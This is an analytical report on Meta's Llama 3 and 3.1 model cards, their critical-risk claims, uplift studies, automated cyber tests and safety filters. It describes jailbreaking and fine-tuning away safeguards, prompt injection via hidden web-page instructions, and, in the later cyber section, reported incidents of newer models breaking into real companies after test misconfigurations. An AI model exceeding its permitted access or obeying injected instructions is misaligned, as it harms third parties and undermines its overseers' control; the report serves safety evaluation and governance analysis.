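# Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 Model Cards and Their Critical-Risk Statements

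## What the two model cards say about risk and responsibility

Meta releases its Llama large language models with open weights, meaning that anyone who accepts the licence can download the learned parameters, run the models on their own computers and modify them. With each release Meta publishes a model card, a document that describes a model's training, intended uses, test results and risks. In the cards for Llama 3 (April 2024) and Llama 3.1 (July 2024), Meta names three critical risks: cyber attacks, harm to children, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons.

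Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B). Meta intended the models for use in English, and they could take in about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July. Its card, on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page at the hosting site Hugging Face, covers 8B, 70B and 405B models that work in eight languages and take in 128,000 tokens. Every size in both releases comes in a base version, trained only to continue a text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer as an assistant. This further training includes safety fine-tuning, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

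The 405B model was by far the largest that Meta had released. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's research paper on the family, reports that training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost fifty times as many as for the largest Llama 2. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per training token, gives the same figure (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵). The paper uses "Llama 3" throughout for the models Meta released in July as Llama 3.1, and all its results concern those models.

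### A decision that Meta cannot take back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it, put a filter in front of it or close the account of someone who misuses it. None of these measures works on copies that other people have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, warns that nobody can recall a released model, and that users can get past its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it or by jailbreaking, which means wording requests to defeat the refusals. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* likewise says that a developer effectively loses control over use once the weights are out. Hugging Face has counted about 1.5 million downloads in a single month for each of the two 8B base models. If someone showed that Llama 3.1 was dangerous, Meta could act on its next release but could do very little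 about the copies already downloaded.

An attacker does not even need a jailbreak, since Meta publishes the base versions as well, and those have not had the safety fine-tuning.

Meta decided separately whether to release its largest model. In its April launch post, Meta (2024) wrote that it was still training a model of about 400B parameters and would decide "when, whether, and how to open source" it after safety evaluations in the following months. The July card covers those evaluations. They were the evidence for a release that could not be undone, so it matters whether readers can find the results.

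### How Meta divides the work

In the April card, Meta assumes that no single level of safety suits every product, so it does the general safety work and leaves the rest to developers, the companies and individuals who build applications on the model. Meta carried out safety fine-tuning, adversarial tests and red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. It also supplied a Responsible Use Guide and separate filters that developers can place around the model. Meta asks developers to weigh helpfulness against caution for their own audience and to assess the "residual risks" it expects to remain. It also treats excessive refusal as a fault to correct, and reports that Llama 3 is much less likely than Llama 2 to refuse a harmless request.

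Meta is blunter about responsibility in the July model card, for Llama 3.1. It prepares the models for generic uses and a standard set of harms, and developers are then "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". The new capabilities give developers more responsibility. Llama 3.1 can work with outside tools such as a search engine, and Meta makes developers responsible for connecting these tools and checking the services behind them. The models can also produce text in languages beyond the eight that Meta supports, but Meta strongly discourages conversation in those languages unless the developer adds fine-tuning and controls. Meta also says that the models should be deployed with further safeguards where the application requires them, and it expects such safeguards in any system where the model acts on its own.

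This arrangement is sensible for a firm that builds a customer-service chatbot, because the firm knows its users and has its own reasons to prevent harm. It suits the critical risks badly, because there the developer may be the attacker, and an attacker will not install the filters. The only remaining protections are whatever Meta did before release and the terms of the licence.

Those terms include a list of banned uses. Under "Misuse", the April card has only a sentence binding users to Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* and a pointer to the latest copy. In the version that accompanies the April models, Meta bans terrorism, the exploitation of children, malware, weapons development, work for nuclear industries and many other uses, from spam to the unlicensed practice of medicine. The policy does not name chemical or biological weapons, which presumably fall under the ban on "illegal weapons".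 The list for Llama 3.1 is nearly the same.

The licence makes the policy part of a contract. If someone breaches the licence, Meta can end it, and they must then delete the model. This applies to the 405B model as well as the smaller ones. Users are also "solely responsible" for judging whether their use is appropriate, and Meta asks the public to report violations by email. These terms give Meta legal grounds to act against a company that openly misuses Llama, but Meta can't see what happens on a private computer, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a chemical attack. The case for releasing the models therefore depends heavily on the claim that they would not help such a person much.

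### The critical-risk passages side by side

In the April card, Meta presents its work on critical risks as extra measures that its process requires "before we make our release decision". The July card has no such sentence. Instead, Meta lists the three risks as areas where it focused its mitigation efforts. The table shows what each card contains.

| | April 2024, Llama 3 | July 2024, Llama 3.1 |
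|---|---|---|
| CBRNE: tests | Repeated testing of the model's responses during training; an uplift test with outside experts, against a web-search baseline | Uplift testing for chemical and biological weapons |
| CBRNE: result | None | None |
| Cyber attacks: tests | How readily the model suggests insecure code; how readily it complies with requests to help an attack | Whether models make human hackers more skilled or faster; whether they can carry out a ransomware attack alone; whether they help with spear phishing |
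| Cyber attacks: result | "in the same range or safer than models of equivalent coding capability" | None |
| Child safety: tests | Expert risk assessments and red teaming | The same, extended to more languages |
| Child safety: result | None | None |

The central idea is uplift, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* defines as the additional risk a new technology brings compared with existing ones, such as web search. An uplift test measures whether people with the model do better at a harmful task than people with only the internet, rather than whether the model knows dangerous things. This is a reasonable test for a release decision, since a model that only repeats what any search would find adds little risk.

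According to the April card, Meta had outside experts assess whether Llama 3 could supply accurate expert knowledge and lower the barriers to CBRNE misuse, compared with what a person could achieve through web search alone. The entry does not report what they found. In the shorter July entry, Meta writes that it tested whether Llama 3.1 could meaningfully increase the ability of malicious actors to plan or carry out attacks, but does not mention outside experts or the web search baseline.

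The July testing is also narrower than its heading, which names chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials. The sentence beneath the heading concerns only chemical and biological weapons, and the paper and blog post Meta published the same day have the same limit. Meta may have thought that text from a language model matters less for a nuclear weapon, where the hard part is getting the fissile material. But Meta does not make that argument, and it would not cover explosives, whose ingredients are far easier to obtain.

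The April card for Llama 3 gives one result on cyber attacks, a ranking against comparable models on CyberSecEval, Meta's own set of security tests. The card does not name the other models or give any rates, so its statement would still be true if Llama 3 and every comparable model complied with half of all requests for help with an attack. The tests measured how willing the model was to help, not how good the help was, so they did not measure uplift.

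Meta asked better questions in July than in April, with studies that come much closer to the harm itself. The studies concern people trying to hack with a model's help, a model acting as an independent agent in a ransomware attack (one that locks a victim's files for payment), and spear phishing, which uses deceptive messages tailored to one target. But Meta states only the aims of these studies and refers readers to a separate cybersecurity paper. It gives no such reference for the weapons testing, and the July card omits the only result the April card reported.

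### Where Meta published its conclusions

Meta published the answers for Llama 3.1 on 23 July, but in documents other than the model card. In its blog post *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), Meta reports that its cyber evaluations had "not detected a meaningful uplift in actor abilities" from the 405B model, and it uses nearly the same words for chemical and biological weapons. The post also includes some details that the card omits. Meta compared use of the model with use of the internet, had help from outside experts, and had in mind attackers of low or moderate skill.

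*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contains a stronger statement. After reporting no significant uplift in its study of attack planning, Meta assesses a "low risk" that releasing the models will increase the danger of biological or chemical attacks. "Not detected" is only a test result, and a small or insensitive test can easily miss a real effect. Judging the risk after release to be "low" also requires assuming that the people and tasks in the test resemble actual attackers and attacks. Meta never specifies in these documents how large an uplift would have to be to count as "meaningful", so a reader cannot tell what finding would have stopped the release.

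The conclusions are missing from the card itself, which may matter because the card is the document that stays with the weights. Someone who comes to the 8B model on Hugging Face two years later sees the card and has no particular reason to know about a blog post. In Meta's defence, it published the card, the post and the paper on the same day, and anyone who wants the results can look them up. But the omission is odder given how Meta describes the card's purpose. In the April launch post, Meta discusses the card under the heading of transparency and writes that it had expanded the card to include more about its approach to safety.

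Meta reports in the April launch post that it evaluated Llama 3 for risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and child exploitation, and that it did further work in each area to limit unwanted responses. It does not report the results of its April uplift test, and the results in the July paper are all for Llama 3.1. It is reasonable to guess that the April models gave no more help than the larger model that followed, but these documents do not confirm it.

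### Child safety

Child safety is the one risk area for which neither the cards nor the surrounding documents report findings. Meta had a team of experts assess whether the model could produce outputs that put children at risk. Their sessions guided further fine-tuning and widened the set of test prompts that Meta ran during development. For Llama 3, Meta added sessions with "objective based methodologies". It does not explain the term, but elsewhere in the July card it says that it gave its red team goals to pursue, such as extracting harmful information. The child-safety sessions probably worked similarly. Content specialists also tested the model, taking account of conditions in particular markets. The child-safety entry in the July card repeats all this almost word for word and adds the new languages.

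*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contains nearly the same paragraph, again with no findings from the sessions. In the July post, Meta adds that it protected its training data from child sexual abuse material and followed design principles from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit. None of these texts gives the number of attacks the experts tried, the share that succeeded, or how far fine-tuning reduced that share. There is an obvious reason not to publish the prompts that worked, but it does not apply to a success rate.

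Fine-tuning is also a limited remedy. It changes how the instruction-tuned model responds, but a person can avoid it by starting from the base version or retraining the model. For this risk, unlike the other two, Meta does not claim in the July documents that the model adds little to what offenders can already do.

### The Llama 4 card

In the card for Llama 4, released on 5 April 2025, Meta (2025) lists the same three critical risks and again puts developers "in the driver seat". The entry on chemical and biological weapons describes "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" but reports no results, and it no longer uses the term "uplift testing". The child-safety entry is more specific about method, describing filtering of the training data as a first step and new tests for prompts that contain several images, but it also reports no results.

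Cyber attacks are the exception, because Meta concludes in the card itself that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". This is an improvement on the July 2024 card, which had no conclusion. But ruling out catastrophe is an easier standard to meet than ruling out meaningful uplift. A model could make ordinary criminals noticeably better at breaking into small businesses, which would surely count as meaningful uplift, without bringing anyone close to a catastrophe.

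## Whether Llama 3.1 helped people plan or carry out attacks in Meta's studies

Meta's claim that Llama 3.1 gives attackers no meaningful uplift depends mainly on two experiments with people. In one, teams planned a fictitious chemical or biological attack, and in the other, Meta employees tried to break into practice computers. Meta found no statistically significant benefit from the model in either experiment. These results are reassuring only to the extent that the experiments could have detected a real benefit.

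### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, researchers usually assign participants at random to work either with the model or with only the internet, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. They also need an outcome they can score, such as whether a participant finished the task or how highly experts rate a written plan.

People vary in ability and luck, so the two groups' scores will differ somewhat even if the model is useless. A statistical test gives the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if the p-value is below 5%.

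A p-value above 5% does not show that the model made no difference, because the study may have been too small to detect one. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared 77 laboratory novices who were given AI models and the internet with 76 who were given only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, with a p-value of 0.759.

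The results don't rule out that AI helped. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

### Planning a chemical or biological attack

The Llama 3 paper describes the design of Meta's weapons study in some detail. Participants worked in teams of two, either both low-skill (no formal training) or both moderate-skill (some training and practical experience in science or operations). Each team had six hours to write a plan covering four stages of an attack, from obtaining materials to delivery.

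Control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3.1 with web search, code execution and a system for retrieving passages from hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. These tools made the study a better test of what a well-equipped user could do than it would have been with a chatbot alone.

Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each stage of every plan on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. They used a Delphi process, which gathers expert judgment over repeated rounds, and Meta then combined the stage scores into one overall score. Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or when it analysed the 70B and 405B models or the chemical and biological scenarios separately.

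However, Meta leaves out most of what a reader would need to interpret this result, including the number of teams, the scores, the size and direction of the difference, and a confidence interval. Meta says that a preliminary study included a "robust power analysis", which ensured that the sample was large enough, but it does not say what size of effect the sample was meant to detect. A sample large enough to detect a doubling of scores can be much too small to detect a 20% improvement.

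A study can also have less power than planned. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did, which cut the power to detect an effect of about that size (roughly a tripling of the odds) to about 73%. Meta's subgroup results add little reassurance, since each subgroup has fewer teams than the whole study and therefore less power.

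Meta also does not say whether the model could refuse requests. If it could, the study partly measured the effect of refusals, which anyone with the weights can remove. The alternative was to use a helpful-only version, which lacks safety fine-tuning. *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Meta's cybersecurity paper (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), used such versions for simulated phishing tests.

### What RAND published about a similar study

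RAND, an American research institute, had published a study with much the same structure six months earlier, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). In it, 12 teams of three role-played attackers, with three teams to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and the other two also had a language model, a different one for each team. The teams had seven weeks and could spend up to 80 hours per member, or up to 240 hours per team, compared with 12 hours per team in Meta's study.

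Eight experts rated the plans' biological and operational feasibility from 1 to 9, also using a Delphi process. Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings with a geometric mean (the square root of their product), so that a plan hopeless in either respect would score low. Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and plans written without one averaged 3.52 (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to form the basis of an effective attack.

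Mouton and colleagues published every team's score, so readers can calculate how large an effect the study rules out. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the study could easily have missed a half-point increase due to the model. Readers cannot do the same calculation for Meta's study.

The scores also depended heavily on who was in a team. Mouton and colleagues added three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to a model. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at jailbreaking and got the highest score, 5.24, though its plan was scored less formally. Judging by its chat logs, the team succeeded because it read academic papers diligently, not because of the model. When teams vary this much, a study needs many of them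 to isolate the effect of a model, so Meta's failure to report how many teams it used is a serious omission.

In the RAND study, one of the models also refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to searching the internet. Mouton and colleagues think this probably explains why they scored about the same as the internet-only teams. The same may have happened in Meta's study.

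Meta's shorter exercise may have been better at detecting any benefit from saving time. One RAND team said its model only saved time, and saving time matters more in six hours than in seven weeks. But six hours also gives a novice little chance to learn how to get good answers from a model.

Both studies stopped at the written plan. Walsh (2024), in a commentary on the RAND study, argued that its conclusion about the risk of an attack may be overstated for this reason. Developers still use planning exercises. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial that compared the company's own model with a rival, Kimi K3. It concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, while acknowledging the small sample, an outlier and the lack of laboratory validation. The small sample makes that conclusion less certain.

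### The hacking study

Meta published much more about its cyber study. Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each participant spent an hour on a hacking challenge with the internet but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Wan and colleagues recorded how many phases of the attack, such as finding a weakness and exploiting it, each person completed and how long each phase took.

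| | Phases completed with the model | Average time saved per phase |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s |

None of these differences was statistically significant. No novice completed all the phases of a challenge, with or without the model.

Comparing people with themselves makes differences in ability between them matter less. But everyone worked without the model for the first hour and with it for the second, so some of the novices' improvement may have come from practice. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also list problems that could have hidden a benefit. Some participants were short of time in the second hour because the session ran into their meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the results which was larger. Meta could have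 largely avoided the practice problem by having half the participants start with the model.

Wan and colleagues also admit that, with such variable performance and so many possible confounders, the study could detect only large effects. They still call the uplift "negligible" for both groups and describe any benefit to novices as marginal. A 22% gain is not obviously marginal, and the results are consistent with either no benefit or one large enough to matter to a beginner. The blog post's statement that Meta had "not detected" a meaningful uplift is more accurate.

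RAND later ran a better-designed study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 participants to work with or without AI, so the results did not depend on which condition people tried first. The AI group used newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

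Novices seemed to gain more than skilled participants in both studies. Neither study establishes this pattern, but their agreement makes it somewhat more likely that the 22% gain in Meta's study came from more than practice. In the later trial, the models refused requests from half of the AI users, so the result may understate what the same models could do without safeguards.

### From a plan to the laboratory

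Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work as well as a good plan. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reserve "real uplift" for cases where AI makes an untrained person competent at a complex practical task. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot is better evidence that such a test is possible than that AI helps.

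The trial by Hong and colleagues was far larger, with 153 novices. They spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. One group could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, and the other had only the internet. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group would complete the core tasks. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group did.

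The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned analysis. But it is more informative than "no significant difference" because it suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

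AI has helped novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus.

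These results give Meta's conclusion some indirect support. The models in the eight-week trial were about a year newer than Llama 3.1 and considerably stronger, yet they helped novices only modestly in the laboratory. If Llama 3.1 did not improve people's plans, it would probably not have helped them much in the laboratory either. But a planning exercise cannot measure how well a model helps someone troubleshoot a failed experiment.

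The modest laboratory result may not hold for newer models either. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, people had to choose the right DNA pieces and a method for joining them before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a correct combination and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Many of the others had failed at a step that a better model could have solved, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. This fits the argument of a 2025 RAND paper that practical know-how is not a reliable barrier.

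Laboratory trials are also hard to fit into a release schedule. According to an account by one of the trial's organisers, published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, so that companies can tighten their safeguards if a trial reveals a problem. But this works only for releases that a company can reverse. Meta could not reverse the release of Llama 3.1, so a trial would have had to come first. The longest exercise in Meta's two human studies lasted six hours.

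## Automated tests and the safeguards released with the models

Meta's hacking study had only 62 participants, and most of the company's evidence on cyber attacks comes from CyberSecEval, a set of tests that software can largely run and mark by itself. The first two versions measured how often a model writes insecure code, agrees to help with an attack, obeys malicious instructions or solves small hacking puzzles. In the third version, published the same day as Llama 3.1, Wan and colleagues added simulated phishing and a ransomware attack that the model had to attempt alone.

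These automated tests measure what a model can do or which requests it will comply with. Unlike the uplift studies, they have no comparison group of people working without the model, and Meta mostly compares the results with those of other models.

### Simulated phishing

In the phishing test, one model played the attacker and another played a victim whose job, home region and interests were invented. The attacker had to build rapport over several messages and then persuade the victim to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious file. Meta used helpful-only versions of Llama so that refusals could not lower the scores.

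*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Llama 3 70B judged 250 test cases for each attacker. The same model also played the victim and was one of the attackers. The judge rated 24% of the 70B model's attempts as successful, but only 14% of the 405B model's. It is odd that the smaller model did better, and the judge may have favoured its own style of writing, but it still rated OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo above both.

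Meta also asked four people to grade ten cases per model for persuasiveness, without knowing which model had written what. They used a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means a moderate ability to build rapport and make somewhat convincing arguments. The 405B model averaged 2.62 and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90, while Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x22B averaged 1.53. With ten cases per model, the 0.28-point gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama is too small to show that GPT-4 Turbo was more persuasive.

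Wan and colleagues conclude that Llama is unlikely to pose a greater risk than the models already available. Their argument is good, since the judge also rated Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model with open weights, above Llama, and a scammer who wanted a persuasive model could already download it. But the test does not show that Llama gives scammers no uplift, because it did not include human scammers working without AI.

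Even a persuasive model might not lead to much more crime. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk assessment must consider how often attackers would use a capability and how much harm would follow, as well as whether the model has it. They point out that the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. Writing the messages may never have been the main difficulty for attackers. But those figures are now old and cover all phishing, whereas Meta tested long conversations tailored to one person.

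### An attack without a human

For the ransomware test, Wan and colleagues gave a model control of one computer and had it attack another, which ran Windows. For 100 rounds, the model issued a command, received the output and chose its next command. Meta made the task easier in some ways, such as giving one account on the target a guessable password and including five leaked logins, one of them genuine, in the model's instructions.

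The Llama models were good at finding open ports and active services, but they could not use this information to gain access, and every attempt to run an exploit failed. None of the four models tested completed any of the challenges Meta classed as high-risk, although the 70B model completed more than half of the simplest ones.

Meta's two July papers give different numbers of runs for this test. The Llama 3 paper reports 20 runs for the 70B model and 23 for the 405B model, while Wan and colleagues report 85 in total. An appendix shows that the larger figure also includes 22 runs of GPT-4 Turbo and 20 of Qwen 2 72B.

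The 405B model's 23 failed runs don't rule out an occasional success. If it could break in once in every ten attempts, there would still be about a 9% chance of all 23 runs failing (0.9²³ ≈ 0.09), and an attacker can make many more than 23 attempts. How the models failed is more reassuring than the number of failures, because they struggled even to choose and apply a suitable exploit.

A more serious limitation is that Meta tested a very simple agent. Wan and colleagues did not fine-tune the model for hacking or use prompting techniques that make it plan or check its work. They acknowledge that a skilled attacker might do better with such methods, and they cite Google's Naptime project, in which models given tools and a multi-step procedure scored up to 20 times higher on CyberSecEval 2. Because people can keep building better tools around downloaded weights, a test at release gives an estimate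 closer to the minimum of what a model can help an attacker do than to the maximum.

Llama did best on the exploitation puzzles. Each puzzle is a small program, and the model has to find an input that makes it misbehave, for instance by overflowing a block of memory. The 405B model got the highest score of any model tested, beating GPT-4 Turbo by 22% or 23% (Wan and colleagues give both figures). Wan and colleagues describe this as incremental progress on toy programs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* adds that Llama did no better than conventional non-AI tools. The comparison is useful because attackers already have those tools.

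### What has changed since 2024

In July 2024, Wan and colleagues wrote that finding flaws in real software required a kind of multi-step reasoning that models could not yet do. But later that year, according to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, an AI agent from Google's Big Sleep project found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software.

By August 2026, Muse Spark, a Meta model newer than Llama 3.1, had broken into a real company during a cybersecurity evaluation, Gold reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Meta, had accidentally given the model internet access by misconfiguring the test. The model then exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, according to CTV News.

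Fortune (2026) described similar incidents in which OpenAI models had breached Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta said it was investigating and promised a full retrospective.

Muse Spark completed the step at which every Llama 3.1 run had failed, and it did so against a system that nobody had prepared for the test. The 2024 results do not show what newer models can do. Muse Spark's success does not show that Llama 3.1 could complete the same step, but the 2024 results may understate what Llama 3.1 can do with the better agent software now available.

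### From optional filters to a system

Wan and colleagues also tested risks to the developers and users of products built on Llama. The 405B model produced insecure code in 31% of the tests that asked it to complete a program, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo. Prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in outside material, worked against it about 22% of the time.

Meta's two papers conflict on a third risk, running malicious code on a user's behalf. Wan and colleagues write that the 405B model complied with such requests 1% of the time, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 10.4%. Neither paper explains the difference.

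Meta responds to these problems with system-level safety, which means placing separate filters around the model. In April it recommended adding two filters to Llama 3. Llama Guard 2 checks prompts and answers, and Code Shield looks for insecure code. In July Meta stated in the model card that the models are not meant to be deployed on their own. It also built a safety layer into its reference system, the example set-up it gives developers.

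The change also affects how Meta measures safety. Wan and colleagues assess the overall risk to developers using results obtained with the filters in place, so their conclusions about this risk apply to Llama combined with its filters.

Code Shield, the simplest of the filters, checks the model's code for known insecure patterns before the code reaches the user. In a test against human labels, it caught 79% of the insecure code, and 96% of its warnings were correct. Wan and colleagues advise developers to use other checks too.

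### How Llama Guard 3 works

Llama Guard 3 is a language model that Meta made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. A developer can have it check the user's prompt, the main model's answer, or both. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories that the text violates. As Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* explains, the probability that Llama Guard 3 assigns to its first token can also serve as a score. Developers can then choose a score threshold for blocking text. A lower threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text.

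The filter covers 14 categories, 13 of them from a standard list by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Child sexual exploitation has its own category, and hacking falls under non-violent crimes. The category for indiscriminate weapons covers all five CBRNE types, a broader range than Meta's uplift study covered.

In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe answers in English, compared with 8.1% for Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of unsafe answers in English but about 80% in the other languages. Meta acknowledges that a filter tends to do best on tests that follow the filter's own policy.

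### What the filter costs

Meta measures safety with two rates. The violation rate is the share of test prompts that a model answers in a way that breaks the safety policy, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Lowering one tends to raise the other. For example, a model that refused every prompt would never break the policy, but it would be useless because it would refuse the harmless prompts too.

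*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports how Llama Guard 3 changed the 405B model's violation and false refusal rates in English. The changes are relative, so the table also applies them to starting rates of 10% for violations and 3% for false refusals, which are assumed for illustration.

| What the filter checks | Change in violations | Change in false refusals | Violations, starting from 10% | False refusals, starting from 3% |
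|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | −76% | +95% | 2.4% | 5.9% |
| Answers only | −75% | +25% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Both | −86% | +102% | 1.4% | 6.1% |

Checking both prompts and answers reduces violations by 86% but roughly doubles false refusals. Checking only the answers achieves most of that reduction with about a quarter of the increase in false refusals. In the example, adding the prompt check would prevent 11 more violations per 1,000 harmful prompts but also block about 23 more of every 1,000 harmless ones. Most products receive far more harmless prompts than harmful ones, so many developers would probably do better to check only the answers.

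The filter helps less in other languages. With both checks on, violations fell by 77% in German, 59% in French and 48% in Italian.

### The filter and the critical risks

For indiscriminate weapons, Meta reports a change of 0% and explains in a footnote that the rates in this category were too low for the test to measure. If the unfiltered model gives no violating answers to the test prompts, even a good filter would show no change. The result suggests that the safety-tuned model usually refused Meta's weapons prompts, but it doesn't show how well Llama Guard would catch a dangerous answer from a model that did not refuse.

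With both checks on, child sexual exploitation violations fell by 59%, one of the smallest reductions of any category. This is the closest the July papers come to a numerical result on child safety, but they don't give a starting rate, so readers can't tell how many harmful answers remained.

The number of cases may also have been small. The reductions in this category were 53% for checking prompts, 47% for checking answers and 59% for both. These match 9, 8 and 10 out of 17 after rounding, though Meta does not publish the counts and larger numbers would fit too. If there were only 17 violating answers, catching one more or fewer would change the result by about six percentage points.

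Meta's results for hacking depend heavily on the test. In the Llama 3 paper, the filter removed 100% of violations in the category of non-violent crimes, which includes hacking. Wan and colleagues found that the same filter reduced violations on CyberSecEval's requests for help with cyber attacks by only 50.4% for the 405B model and 53.9% for the 70B model. The second test is more relevant to the critical risk because all of its prompts concern cyber attacks. When the filter checked both requests and answers, it also wrongly blocked 10% of borderline but acceptable requests, compared with 2% when it checked only answers.

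Some requests are hard for any filter to classify because an honest administrator and an attacker could ask the same question. Lukošiūtė and Swanda put 100 realistic technical questions to three leading models, none of them Llama. The models answered at least 90% of the questions but complied with only 45% to 60% of a sample of the more openly malicious prompts in CyberSecEval 2. A low violation rate on openly malicious prompts is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles ambiguous ones.

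### Prompt Guard and rare attacks

Prompt Guard is a small classifier that detects attacks on the model itself. It has 86 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as Llama Guard 3, so developers can run it on every input with little extra computation. It labels each text as benign, a jailbreak or an injection. A typical injection is a hidden instruction on a web page for an AI assistant to recommend a certain product.

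Prompt Guard scored almost perfectly on examples similar to its training data. Wan and colleagues found that it caught 71.4% of a harder set of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. Indirect injections arrive through outside material such as a web page or an email.

When attacks are rare, a 1% false alarm rate can make most of Prompt Guard's warnings wrong. Suppose an email assistant reads 10,000 messages, of which 10 contain an attack. Prompt Guard would catch about 7 of the attacks but also flag about 100 harmless messages, so only about 7% of its warnings would be correct. If 1,000 of the messages contained attacks, it would catch 714 and wrongly flag 90 harmless messages, and 89% of its warnings would be correct.

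The developer therefore has to decide how the assistant should handle flagged emails. Deleting them all would lose about 14 harmless messages for each attack stopped. Asking the user to confirm before the assistant acts on a flagged message would do much less harm. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard on each application's own data, which should reduce the false alarms.

### An outside rating

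MLCommons, whose list of hazards Meta used for Llama Guard, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. For the French-language version, MLCommons' report *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct* rates the model "Good" overall, the middle of five grades. The benchmark covers 12 hazards, including CBRNE weapons and child sexual exploitation, and assumes a malicious or self-harming user with little or moderate knowledge.

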